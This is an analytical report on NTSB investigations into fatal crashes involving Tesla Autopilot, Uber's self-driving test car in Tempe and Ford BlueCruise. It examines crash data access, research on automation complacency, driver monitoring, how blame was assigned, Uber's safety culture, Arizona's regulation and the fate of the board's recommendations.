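Bloomberg reported in April 2018 that there was no evidence Tesla had withheld information from the NTSB in the Mountain View investigation or earlier cases. A later lawsuit, over a crash the board did not investigate, raises more concern about what a company may overlook or fail to disclose.

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked for the video and sensor data that the car had stored around the collision. Tesla said it could not find them. A highway patrol investigator had earlier taken the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted.

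The plaintiffs' experts then examined the computer themselves. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker known as greentheonly had recovered the missing data from it, along with signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the crash. Tesla later found that copy on its own servers. Its lawyers acknowledged mistakes but denied that the company had hidden anything.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused in early 2026 to overturn the verdict. The jury was deciding whether Tesla's product and warnings were defective, so its verdict does not establish that the company concealed data. But the recovery of the data is important for accident investigation. The highway patrol had asked for the data and the plaintiffs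 had demanded them through the court, and both had been told that the data were unavailable. The data were recovered because an expert was able to read the computer without Tesla's help.

A company that produces data may still choose which data to produce. flyingpenguin's *Guide to Tesla Hiding Their Crash Data*, a polemical blog post, says that Tesla has objected in lawsuits that a full data set would be burdensome to produce and proprietary, and has offered the data points it considered relevant. The post estimates that ten minutes of driving generates 5 to 10 gigabytes of raw data. That figure may be too high, but a party that receives only selected variables cannot easily tell what else was available.

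### What a standard recorder would add

An EDR avoids some of these problems because investigators can buy a tool to read it. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule to extend the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raise the sampling rate from two to ten times a second. The original timetable applied it to most new cars with EDRs from September 2027. The rule still did not require carmakers to install an EDR or to record what an automated system had detected or decided.

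A 20-second recording would have covered the whole final sequence at Mountain View and at Tempe. Investigators could have read the speed and braking from it without asking Tesla or Uber, but they would not have learned which lane lines Autosteer was following or how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg. At Williston, the most revealing evidence was Brown's pattern of touching the wheel over 37 minutes, and the recording would have missed almost all of it. In 2017, the board had asked for a wider set of data designed for automated cars.

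A crash or fire can also destroy the recorded data. After a Tesla hit a tree in Texas in 2021, fire destroyed the car's main storage device and damaged the module that controls the airbags and seat belts. The NTSB sent that module to its own recorder laboratory. Such a module can hold data on the car's speed, acceleration and seat belt use, but it leaves out most of what the driving software did.

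Aircraft carry recorders that are built to survive a crash and that store data in a format investigators can easily read. Jim Hall, a former NTSB chairman, told Bloomberg in 2018 that it would take legislation to protect investigators' access to car data in a similar way.

Public access is a separate problem. Carmakers must now report certain crashes involving automation to NHTSA, but can ask the agency to keep parts of their reports confidential. In early 2026 the news site Electrek reported that Tesla had redacted the descriptions of crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, while competitors such as Waymo published theirs. NHTSA can read the full reports, but outsiders cannot judge what went wrong from the redacted versions. The NTSB's dockets contain much more detail but cover far fewer crashes.

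### Cooperation or legal power?

Cooperation may have mattered more than the law in these cases. The board could subpoena records, and Bloomberg noted that obstruction could lead to criminal charges in extreme cases. Yet the NTSB's accounts describe Tesla and Uber supplying data and helping to interpret them, rather than a court ordering them to do so. A subpoena can produce a file or an engineer's testimony, but a willing engineer is likely to explain an unfamiliar format faster and may mention something the investigators did not know to ask about.

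Still, the companies' cooperation is hard to separate from the board's legal power, because Tesla and Uber both knew that the board could go to court if they refused. The threat of removal from the investigation was weak. The board had previously expelled large companies, including American Airlines and UPS, but Tesla decided it would rather speak publicly than keep its place in the investigation. At Tempe, Vasquez's cooperation would not have been enough, because her account of the phone was wrong and the police needed records from companies outside the investigation to contradict it.

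Cooperation therefore explains much of what the board received. How much of it the board could verify depended instead on whether another source existed, such as Volvo's modules or a streaming service, or whether someone outside the company could read the original data, as at Key Largo. Decisions made before the crash also limited what evidence existed. At Williston, investigators would have had no image of the trailer even if Tesla had been entirely open or a court had ordered it to surrender the card.

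## Did automation complacency explain the crashes?

The NTSB attributed each driver's failure to watch the road partly to the automation, citing "overreliance" at Williston and Mountain View and "automation complacency" at Tempe. It used "complacency" to mean the loss of performance that comes from poorly monitoring a system, typically one that rarely fails. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two later Ford crashes, defines overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it or in situations that do not suit its design.

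Both definitions mainly describe behaviour. If overreliance means failing to monitor, then "inattention due to overreliance", the NTSB's wording for the Williston crash, is almost circular. The explanation adds something only if automation makes people less attentive than they would otherwise be. Researchers have good evidence that it does in general, but it is harder to show that it did so for Joshua Brown, Walter Huang or Rafaela Vasquez.

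### What the laboratory research found

The board relied heavily on the work of the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures.

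When monitoring was the only task, however, participants noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

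This condition matters for the crashes because a driver using Autopilot officially has only one task, supervising. Vasquez had little else to do either, apart from making occasional notes on a tablet. In a car, the competing task is usually one the driver has added, such as using a phone. The experiments therefore do more to explain why people busy with another task neglect the automation than why they took up that task. But the experiments lasted only two hours per person, and failures were frequent enough for researchers to count, so they cannot rule out that someone with nothing else to do would stop watching after months without a serious failure.

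### Why better automation can make supervision worse

The Tempe report also cites older research on vigilance, which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Reduced vigilance can therefore cancel some or all of the benefit of better automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 100, so that an uncorrected error occurs every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, an uncorrected error occurs every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

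The 1993 experiment supports this only indirectly, since it mainly compared constant and varying reliability. The NTSB cites a more recent and more directly relevant laboratory study, in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. In an earlier study, half the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers needed less than half a second to reach 80 percent accuracy. People seem more likely to miss hazards when they don't expect them.

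### What drivers do on real roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 29 volunteers who borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. Volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted.

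Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups. In two groups, drivers were more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month, as the complacency theory predicts. Distraction did not increase in the third group, whose members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start. These drivers had the latest software, but the researchers had also recruited them because they drove a lot on highways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. An earlier study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found a stronger trend, with drivers more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning.

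The third group's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust builds gradually with use. It does fit a simpler explanation, that drivers do other things because automation lets them. Drivers may also switch automation on when the road is easy and they already want to do something else, which would make automation's effect look larger than it is. With 29 people in three groups, the study can show that distraction and automation are associated, but not precisely how much of the distraction automation causes.

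Automation can increase distraction without increasing crashes if it prevents enough of them by itself. Tesla made a similar claim after a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, saying that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Levin and Beene, 2019, *Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash*). Independent support for this claim is weak. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported in July 2024 that their study of Nissan and BMW models found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

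### Hands, eyes and attention

A carmaker that expects drivers to lose attention can try to detect when they do. Tesla relied on steering wheel torque for this, as did several competitors, including Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz. In its Williston report, the NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task.

IIHS later measured how drivers adapt to this kind of steering-wheel sensor. Researchers gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. In a month, the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For roughly half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. The sensor therefore gave many false alarms, and it also could not detect when a driver with hands on the wheel was looking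 elsewhere.

The drivers quickly learned to answer warnings before they escalated. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent between the first week and the fourth, while escalations fell by 64 percent. In the seconds around each warning, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the system trained people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

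Brown's log at Williston shows much the same pattern: he responded promptly to warnings, then went back to driving hands-off. The study makes the board's criticism of the design more convincing, because ordinary volunteers developed the habit within weeks. It also suggests that "complacency" is not quite the right word, since these drivers were closely monitoring the timing of the warnings instead of the road.

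A camera pointed at the driver measures attention more directly. When the board wrote its Williston report, Cadillac's Super Cruise already used a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, also has a camera, but the two crashes in the 2026 report show what it can miss.

In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. The camera system had warned the Ford's driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. But a brief glance at the road could reset the timer. In the last 5 seconds he looked ahead for a total of about 1 second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He otherwise looked mainly at the central screen, where he had been seeking directions to a charging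 station.

A simulator experiment that the board cited suggests Ford's threshold was too lenient. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The drivers were all steering manually, so the figures may not apply exactly to drivers supervising automation.

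A week after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E on BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia. The board found a different weakness in that crash: the camera system could not distinguish a driver who was watching the road from one who was looking at a phone held in front of it. Even a perfect eye tracker would not detect a driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention. Many carmakers fall short of even the current state of the art. When IIHS (2024) rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

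The camera did help investigators. At Williston they could only infer from the lack of braking that Brown was not watching the road, but at San Antonio they could follow the driver's gaze almost to the moment of impact.

### A lapse or a choice?

Complacency can mean that a person's attention fades without their noticing, or that they decide to look away because they have learned from experience that it is safe. The difference affects the remedy. An alert or a second operator may catch a lapse, but someone who has decided to watch television may need a supervisor who checks on them.

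The board did not separate deliberate distraction from automation complacency in the Tempe crash. It called Vasquez's longest look away from the road "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also found that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both can be true if 73 uneventful trips had persuaded her that streaming a show was low-risk. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg reasoned this way in his concurring statement, where he asked why anyone would do such a thing and pointed to those trips.

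The timing supports the view that the Uber operator chose to divert her attention. Her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., more than 20 minutes before Uber's software took control for the last time, so her attention did not simply wear out during that final stretch. If complacency was responsible, it had developed on earlier trips. The best test would be to compare her behaviour on her first and last trips, but the board's analysis of her actions covered only the night of the crash.

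The Mountain View crash fits the theory less well. Under the theory, people stop watching because failures are rare, but Huang had told his family that Autopilot often steered towards this barrier, so he should have been most alert there. Perhaps he trusted the system in general and forgot about the exception, or perhaps he was confident he would catch the error again. But a game on his phone could explain his failure to react even if neither is true. The board named both distraction and overreliance, but it had much better evidence for distraction.

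The Williston crash has the longest record of hands-off driving, but there is no evidence of what Brown was doing instead. In the Culver City crash, the Tesla detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes 48 seconds before it hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph. The driver survived and told investigators he had been looking ahead, but a witness said he had been looking down at what appeared to be a mobile device. The board could not establish whether he had been using his phone, but still found that he had relied too heavily on Autopilot.

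None of these investigations compared drivers using automation with drivers of ordinary cars, who also look at phones and crash. After the Mountain View meeting, Chairman Robert Sumwalt likened the crash to "thousands more that happen every year due to distraction" (quoted in CollisionWeek 2020). The IIHS studies show that groups of drivers are more distracted with automation on, so automation probably contributed to some of the crashes. But the studies cannot show that any one driver would have been watching the road without it.

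The board has nevertheless become more confident in linking distraction to overreliance. At Mountain View it listed the two side by side. In the San Antonio probable cause, which Collision Repair Mag quotes, it described the distraction as "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. But a driver looking for a charging station might well study the screen in a car without automation. In Philadelphia the board found the same link for a driver who was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit. If almost any inattentive driver with the automation on counts as overreliant, the finding does little to explain a particular crash.

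### Does the name "Autopilot" matter?

Board member Christopher Hart objected to the name "Autopilot" after the Williston crash. Germany's transport minister had also criticised it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. In the Tempe report, the board extended the complaint to Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist.

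A 2019 survey it cited, by Eric Teoh of IIHS, asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe with five systems, giving only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names. The name therefore affects what people expect before they use the system.

The name "Autopilot" probably matters less once drivers have experience with the system. Huang had seen Autopilot make mistakes, and Vasquez had been trained by Uber, whose system did not have that name. Volunteers using the more modestly named Pilot Assist also became distracted. A misleading name may lead a buyer to trust a car too much at first, but months of trouble-free driving can do the same whatever the system is called.

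### Does the board blame the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she found in accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

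Complacency is an obvious possible explanation for Vasquez's inattention. Uber chose the software, the braking limits and the number of operators, but the board named only her in the probable cause. Green, the human-factors specialist, disputes that choice. He also objects to the word "complacency" because it places the fault in a person's mind rather than in her circumstances. He argues that Vasquez became comfortable looking away because Uber gave her a task that nobody could perform well for 73 laps of the same route.

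Green traces the board's choice to a habit of blaming the last event before a crash, and sees the same habit in NHTSA's figure that human error is involved in 94 percent of crashes. That figure counts crashes that the driver had the last chance to prevent, and NHTSA warns that the figure does not assign fault. Hart and Landsberg both cited figures of 90 percent or more for driver error in their statements, without that warning.

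Parts of Green's case go too far. He faults Uber's system for not prompting Vasquez to take over early enough, as he expects a Level 3 system to do. But Uber had told her to watch the road constantly because the software might not detect its own errors. Green is also more convincing about wandering attention than about watching a television show, because research showing that people monitor badly does not show that they cannot avoid starting a video.

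The board's best defence is that it also faulted Uber. It found that the company "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", and listed the lack of countermeasures as a contributing factor. On this reasoning, complacency counts against the designer, because a company can plan for a predictable human weakness. Hart had drawn the same conclusion in the Williston investigation, writing that the car itself must prevent the automation from running in unsuitable conditions. None of the board's six recommendations after Tempe was about punishing or replacing operators. It sent two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle regulators and one to Uber.

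This answers the charge that the board ignored the designer, but it does not justify the wording of the probable cause, which is the part most people read. Three months later, in its probable cause for the Mountain View crash, the NTSB named both the automation and the driver. It could similarly have named Uber's test programme alongside Vasquez in the Tempe finding without excusing her.

### What the courts did at Tempe

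The law treated the operator and the company even more differently than the board did. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Tempe's county prosecutor had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the criminal case went to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor for neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Polk announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but she sent the case back for further investigation of what Vasquez could have seen.

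A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she accepted a plea agreement and admitted the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The board's choice of probable cause does not explain this outcome. Polk cleared Uber eight months before the board published its findings about the company's safety failings, and Tempe police had concluded in 2018 that Vasquez could have avoided the crash. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a known risk, so her plea fits a deliberate choice better than an involuntary lapse. But a plea agreement is a compromise, and without a trial, no jury decided how far the design of Uber's tests excused her.

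The same question may arise in Philadelphia. Prosecutors charged the driver of the Ford with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case still had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday. The NTSB included the driver's impairment and distraction in the probable cause, and listed Ford's failure to integrate its speed controls properly with BlueCruise as a contributing factor.

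## What did the board find about safety culture at Uber?

Much of the NTSB's analysis of the Tempe crash concerned Uber, Rafaela Vasquez's employer. The board found that an "inadequate safety culture" at the company's self-driving unit had created the conditions for her prolonged distraction. ISHN reported that Chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

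Investigators cannot examine a culture the way they examine a brake. To find evidence about Uber's, the NTSB compared the unit with a safety management system (SMS), a formal programme for controlling risk that is best known from aviation. An SMS has four parts:

- Safety policy sets out methods, responsibilities and organisational structure.
- Risk management determines which hazards need new or better controls.
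- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work and looks for new hazards.
- Safety promotion uses training and communication to build good habits across the organisation.

The board found weaknesses in all four.

### A unit with no safety manager

Uber's self-driving unit had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years. In Tempe, 254 operators and 16 supervisors ran 40 test cars. Yet the unit had no operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager, and so was responsible both for getting the tests done and for judging whether they were safe.

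The unit had a technical team called System Safety, but Uber had no safety plan for its road tests. Staff instead had the company's general "norms", such as "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", neither of which specifies how often a supervisor should check on an operator.

According to TechYes (2019), Uber accepted that it had no formal safety plan but replied that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together amounted to one. No federal rule required a plan. Uber's reply has some merit, because the company did have written rules on phones, seat belts, driving hours and drugs, but it did not apply them all consistently.

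Drug testing is the clearest example. Uber's policy called for tests before employment, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. In practice, only employees who had joined by May 2017 took a test before starting work. Vasquez joined that June and never took one. Her supervisor, who arrived soon after the crash, did not ask for a test either. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* overstates the lapse by stating that Uber had never tested employees for drugs.

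A police specialist examined Vasquez at the scene and saw no grounds for a blood test. The board ruled out impairment, so the lapse in testing did not cause the crash, but it meant the board had no laboratory result to rely on.

### From two operators to one

On risk management, the board cited Uber's decisions to disable Volvo's braking system and hold back its own, but it called the cut from two people per test car to one "even more significant". Until autumn 2017, one person sat behind the wheel and watched the road while a second, the "event tagger", followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that the person behind the wheel could use, and removed the tagger. It told investigators that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had begun her training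 as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017.

The board agreed that the tablet was simpler to use, but found that each operator now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. It also thought the second person could watch the road and remind the first of their duties.

When Uber removed the tagger, losing a reminder to pay attention may have mattered more than losing a second person who could spot hazards. A tagger looking at a laptop might have missed Elaine Herzberg too, but few people would stream a television show beside a colleague. Uber also relied on operators to report each other's violations, and the tagger was the person best placed to do so. Fortune (2019) noted that General Motors' Cruise, a competitor, used two operators, so Uber was not simply following industry practice.

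### Cameras that supervisors rarely checked

Every Uber test car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, so the company could have monitored its operators. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings, and Uber said it usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The company could not document how often it made spot checks, because it kept a record only when it found something wrong.

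Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary rules required dismissal for using a phone while operating a test car. Uber therefore knew before the crash that training and written rules were not enough. Nobody knows how many recordings Uber watched, so the 18 cases cannot be used to estimate how common phone use was.

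Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Her record and bonus are weak evidence that she had been following the rules, because Uber had apparently not checked the recordings.

The board's case on safety promotion was weaker. It objected that the phone policy was part of a larger booklet and that operators did not sign it separately. But Vasquez had gone through the policy in training and signed a general promise to follow the programme's rules. The rule against using phones in the driver's seat also appeared on posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe. A separate signature would probably have made little difference to someone who already knew the rule.

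### What Arizona required

The board also faulted Arizona's oversight of the tests. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order telling state agencies to support self-driving tests. It required that someone, in the car or elsewhere, be able to direct the car if necessary, but it did not require companies to apply for permission. The order also set up an oversight committee to advise on how best to advance testing.

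Ducey issued another order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing with nobody in the car to declare in writing that the car met federal standards or was exempt from them, and that it could reach a safe state if its system failed. The transport department had no process for checking these declarations. Companies testing with a person in the car, such as Uber, only had to follow existing law, so Uber filed no declaration.

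Arizona had competed for Uber's business. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, says that Uber chose the state partly for its light regulation, after California revoked Uber's licences for flouting the rules there. In December 2016 Arizona's governor announced that "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads", according to a University of York course on FutureLearn.

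The board compared Arizona with two stricter states. These were their rules for tests with a person in the car:

| | Arizona, March 2018 | California | Pennsylvania, from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None needed | Compulsory permit | Voluntary permit; all six companies testing there obtained one |
| Earlier testing | No requirement | In controlled conditions | In simulation and on a closed course |
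| Operator | No special training | Specially trained; must actively monitor the car | Trained; the company must have measures against fatigue and inattention |
| Second person | No requirement | Not among the conditions the board lists | Above 25 mph, unless a lone operator has enhanced training |

It is uncertain whether stricter rules would have saved Herzberg. The board acknowledged that no one had comprehensively studied whether state regulations worked. California's permit might have allowed a lone operator. Pennsylvania's guidance would have required a second person or extra training for tests on a 45 mph road like Mill Avenue, but officials wrote it after the crash, partly in response to it. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh before then without any state guidance. An Arizona review would at least have forced Uber to explain how it kept operators attentive.

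Ducey suspended Uber's testing on 26 March 2018 but did not tighten the rules for other companies. When the board published its report 20 months later, any other developer could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

### A warning five days before the crash

In December 2018 The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reported that a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed a warning to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, and six other executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before Herzberg died. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology.

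According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, Miller added that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". One car had driven along a pavement for several metres. Another had avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. Miller complained that senior managers did not review the logs of such incidents for days or weeks.

The Uber manager proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85 percent and stopping tests after every accident. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he also wanted a second operator back in each car. He urged the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018).

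The email is one manager's account. Miller ran operations for Uber's self-driving trucks, not the Tempe cars, and was working for another self-driving truck company by the time the email became public. But he made his claims five days before the crash, and The Information checked them with current and former employees. Uber probably could not have rebuilt its test programme in five days, though it could have stopped the tests.

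The board did not discuss the email in its operations report or in its final account of Uber's safety culture, although the email had been public for 11 months when the board adopted the final report. This is a serious gap, because how leaders respond to a warning is more direct evidence of culture than the format of a phone policy. The working group that wrote the operations report consisted of one NTSB investigator and Uber's head of system safety. Nothing suggests that Uber kept the email out, but under the party system the company was helping to establish the facts about its own culture.

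### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It closed the Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off the staff there. It then carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one, led by Christopher Hart, who had been on the board when it decided the Williston case. Hart's team recommended that Uber develop a safety management system (SMS).

Tests resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber had made these organisational changes:

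- Two people rode in each car, and nobody spent more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat.
- A new camera system sounded a chime if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- A separate safety department, under an experienced safety manager, took over training and operational safety from the operations department.
- Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

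The board concluded that these changes "begin to address" the problems. The camera system addressed what had gone wrong most directly, because it would have reported Vasquez's long looks away from the road. The SMS was still at an early stage in May 2019. Uber expected it to take four or five more years, but sold the unit before that time was up. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber also promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. Tests on a short loop at low speed could show that Uber had adopted new procedures, but not whether it would keep following them under pressure to expand.

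### Did the culture cause the crash?

Some of the failings are much more closely related to the crash than others. The single operator and the unwatched cameras have a plausible direct link to what Vasquez did. The lack of drug testing and of a fatigue policy is evidence that Uber was careless about safety, but it did not cause Herzberg's death, because the board ruled out impairment and found no sign of fatigue.

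Reviewing the camera recordings could have prevented the crash if Vasquez had used her phone on earlier shifts and Uber had caught her, but the board did not establish whether she had used it before. It is also plausible, though hard to prove, that she would have left the phone alone if she had known supervisors were watching.

Macrae makes a broader case against Uber. He analysed 48 documents, including 23 press reports that he says covered parts of the unit's culture the board had not explored. According to these reports, leaders wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and put great weight on the number of miles the cars drove themselves. This reportedly contributed to the switch to one operator. In November 2017 managers set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers reportedly restricted emergency braking to make the ride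 smoother. Staff had no authority to halt testing if they thought it unsafe.

If these reports are right, commercial pressure helps explain both the missing second operator and the weak braking. Uber itself gave some support to the first claim when it told the board that using one operator let it run more cars. The second claim is less certain, because Uber had given investigators a technical reason for the weak braking, the risk of false alarms, and it stopped carrying passengers in the same month that it reportedly set the comfort target. Commercial pressure and concern about false alarms may both have played a part.

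Macrae also argues that a culture that overlooked warnings produced software that discounted them, for example by waiting one second before emergency braking. But a careful company might also have chosen a delay to deal with false alarms. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case and on some contested reporting.

Hindsight is a problem for both Macrae and the board. They examined Uber because someone had died, and after a death any missing document can look like a cause. The criticism is fairest where it rests on what Uber knew before the crash, because it then doesn't depend on hindsight. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, it had caught 18 operators using phones, and one of its own managers had asked for the second operator back.

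It is harder to show that the lack of a safety division or a formal plan made a difference, because the board did not compare Uber with developers that had avoided a fatal crash. In January 2019, 62 developers held permits to test in California, but by late that year only 16 developers had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety report. Many of the others may have had good internal plans, but informality like Uber's may also have been common.

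The board also defined culture partly as values and attitudes, but most of its evidence concerned procedures and job titles. A company can have every document a safety management system requires and still ignore its engineers. The evidence better supports a finding that Uber managed safety poorly than a finding about what people there believed.

### Why the board made no such finding about Tesla

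The NTSB did not explain why it examined Uber's organisation so much more closely than Tesla's. One likely reason is that Uber employed the person behind the wheel. It trained her, set her shifts and could watch her on camera, much as an airline or a bus company supervises its crews. The board has long investigated such companies, and it sent a specialist in motor carrier operations to Tempe. Joshua Brown and Walter Huang drove their own cars, so Tesla had no driver shifts or supervisors for the board to inspect.

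Access probably mattered too. Uber shared the results of its reviews and presented its new safety programme to investigators at its headquarters, whereas Tesla lost its place in the Mountain View investigation within three weeks of the crash. Baker reports in *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* that the board's Ensar Becic said the Tempe investigation was not necessarily about Uber's unit, and hoped the company's willingness to share its experience would help others.

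Neither reason made it impossible to investigate Tesla's organisation. The board could have asked who at Tesla assessed the risk of inattentive drivers, who could delay a release, and what the company learned from Williston before another of its cars went under a trailer at Delray Beach in 2019. Macrae suggests that the repetition may reflect "insensitivity to experience", a failure to act on what earlier events had shown. The board could also have subpoenaed internal records, but some of the most relevant evidence, such as the email from Tesla's president, emerged only through the Huang family's lawsuit.

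Uber opened its organisation to investigators and received a detailed finding about its safety culture, while Tesla received no such finding. This difference could also discourage other companies from cooperating as openly with the board.

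## What became of the recommendations?

The NTSB made 22 recommendations in its three reports: seven after Williston in 2017, six after Tempe in 2019 and nine after Mountain View in 2020. Ten went to NHTSA, including one that the Department of Transportation passed on to it, so the regulator's attitude mattered more than any company's.

The table covers 18 of the 22 recommendations and gives the latest classification of each, with its date. The February 2021 entries come from NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), which responded to a federal proposal on automated driving. Most of the 2026 entries come from NTSB (2026), a set of letters that followed its report on the two Ford crashes. The closing dates for H-17-43 and H-19-52 come from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

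| Subject | Number and recipient | Request | Response | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | H-17-37, Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand a crash involving automation | Left it to voluntary standards | Closed–Unacceptable Action/Superseded, March 2026 |
| | H-17-39, NHTSA | Use that definition as a benchmark for what new cars record | Dropped a planned rule in 2025 | Closed–Unacceptable Action/Superseded, March 2026 |
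| | H-17-40, NHTSA | Require reports of incidents, crashes and miles driven | Ordered crash reports in 2021 | Closed–Unacceptable Action/Superseded, March 2026 |
| Limits on where the system works | H-17-38, NHTSA | Find a way to verify that carmakers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions | Declined in 2018 and 2020 | Open–Unacceptable Response, February 2021 |
| | H-17-41, six carmakers | Build in those limits | Five replied | Open–Acceptable Response for five, Unacceptable for Tesla, February 2021 |
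| | H-17-43, two carmakers' associations | Tell members why the limits matter | – | Closed, September 2024 |
| | H-20-1, NHTSA | Test collision avoidance against barriers and crossing vehicles | Began research | Open–Initial Response Received, February 2021 |
| | H-20-2, NHTSA | Evaluate Autopilot for defects | Declined in 2020, investigated from 2021 | Open–Acceptable Response, March 2026 |
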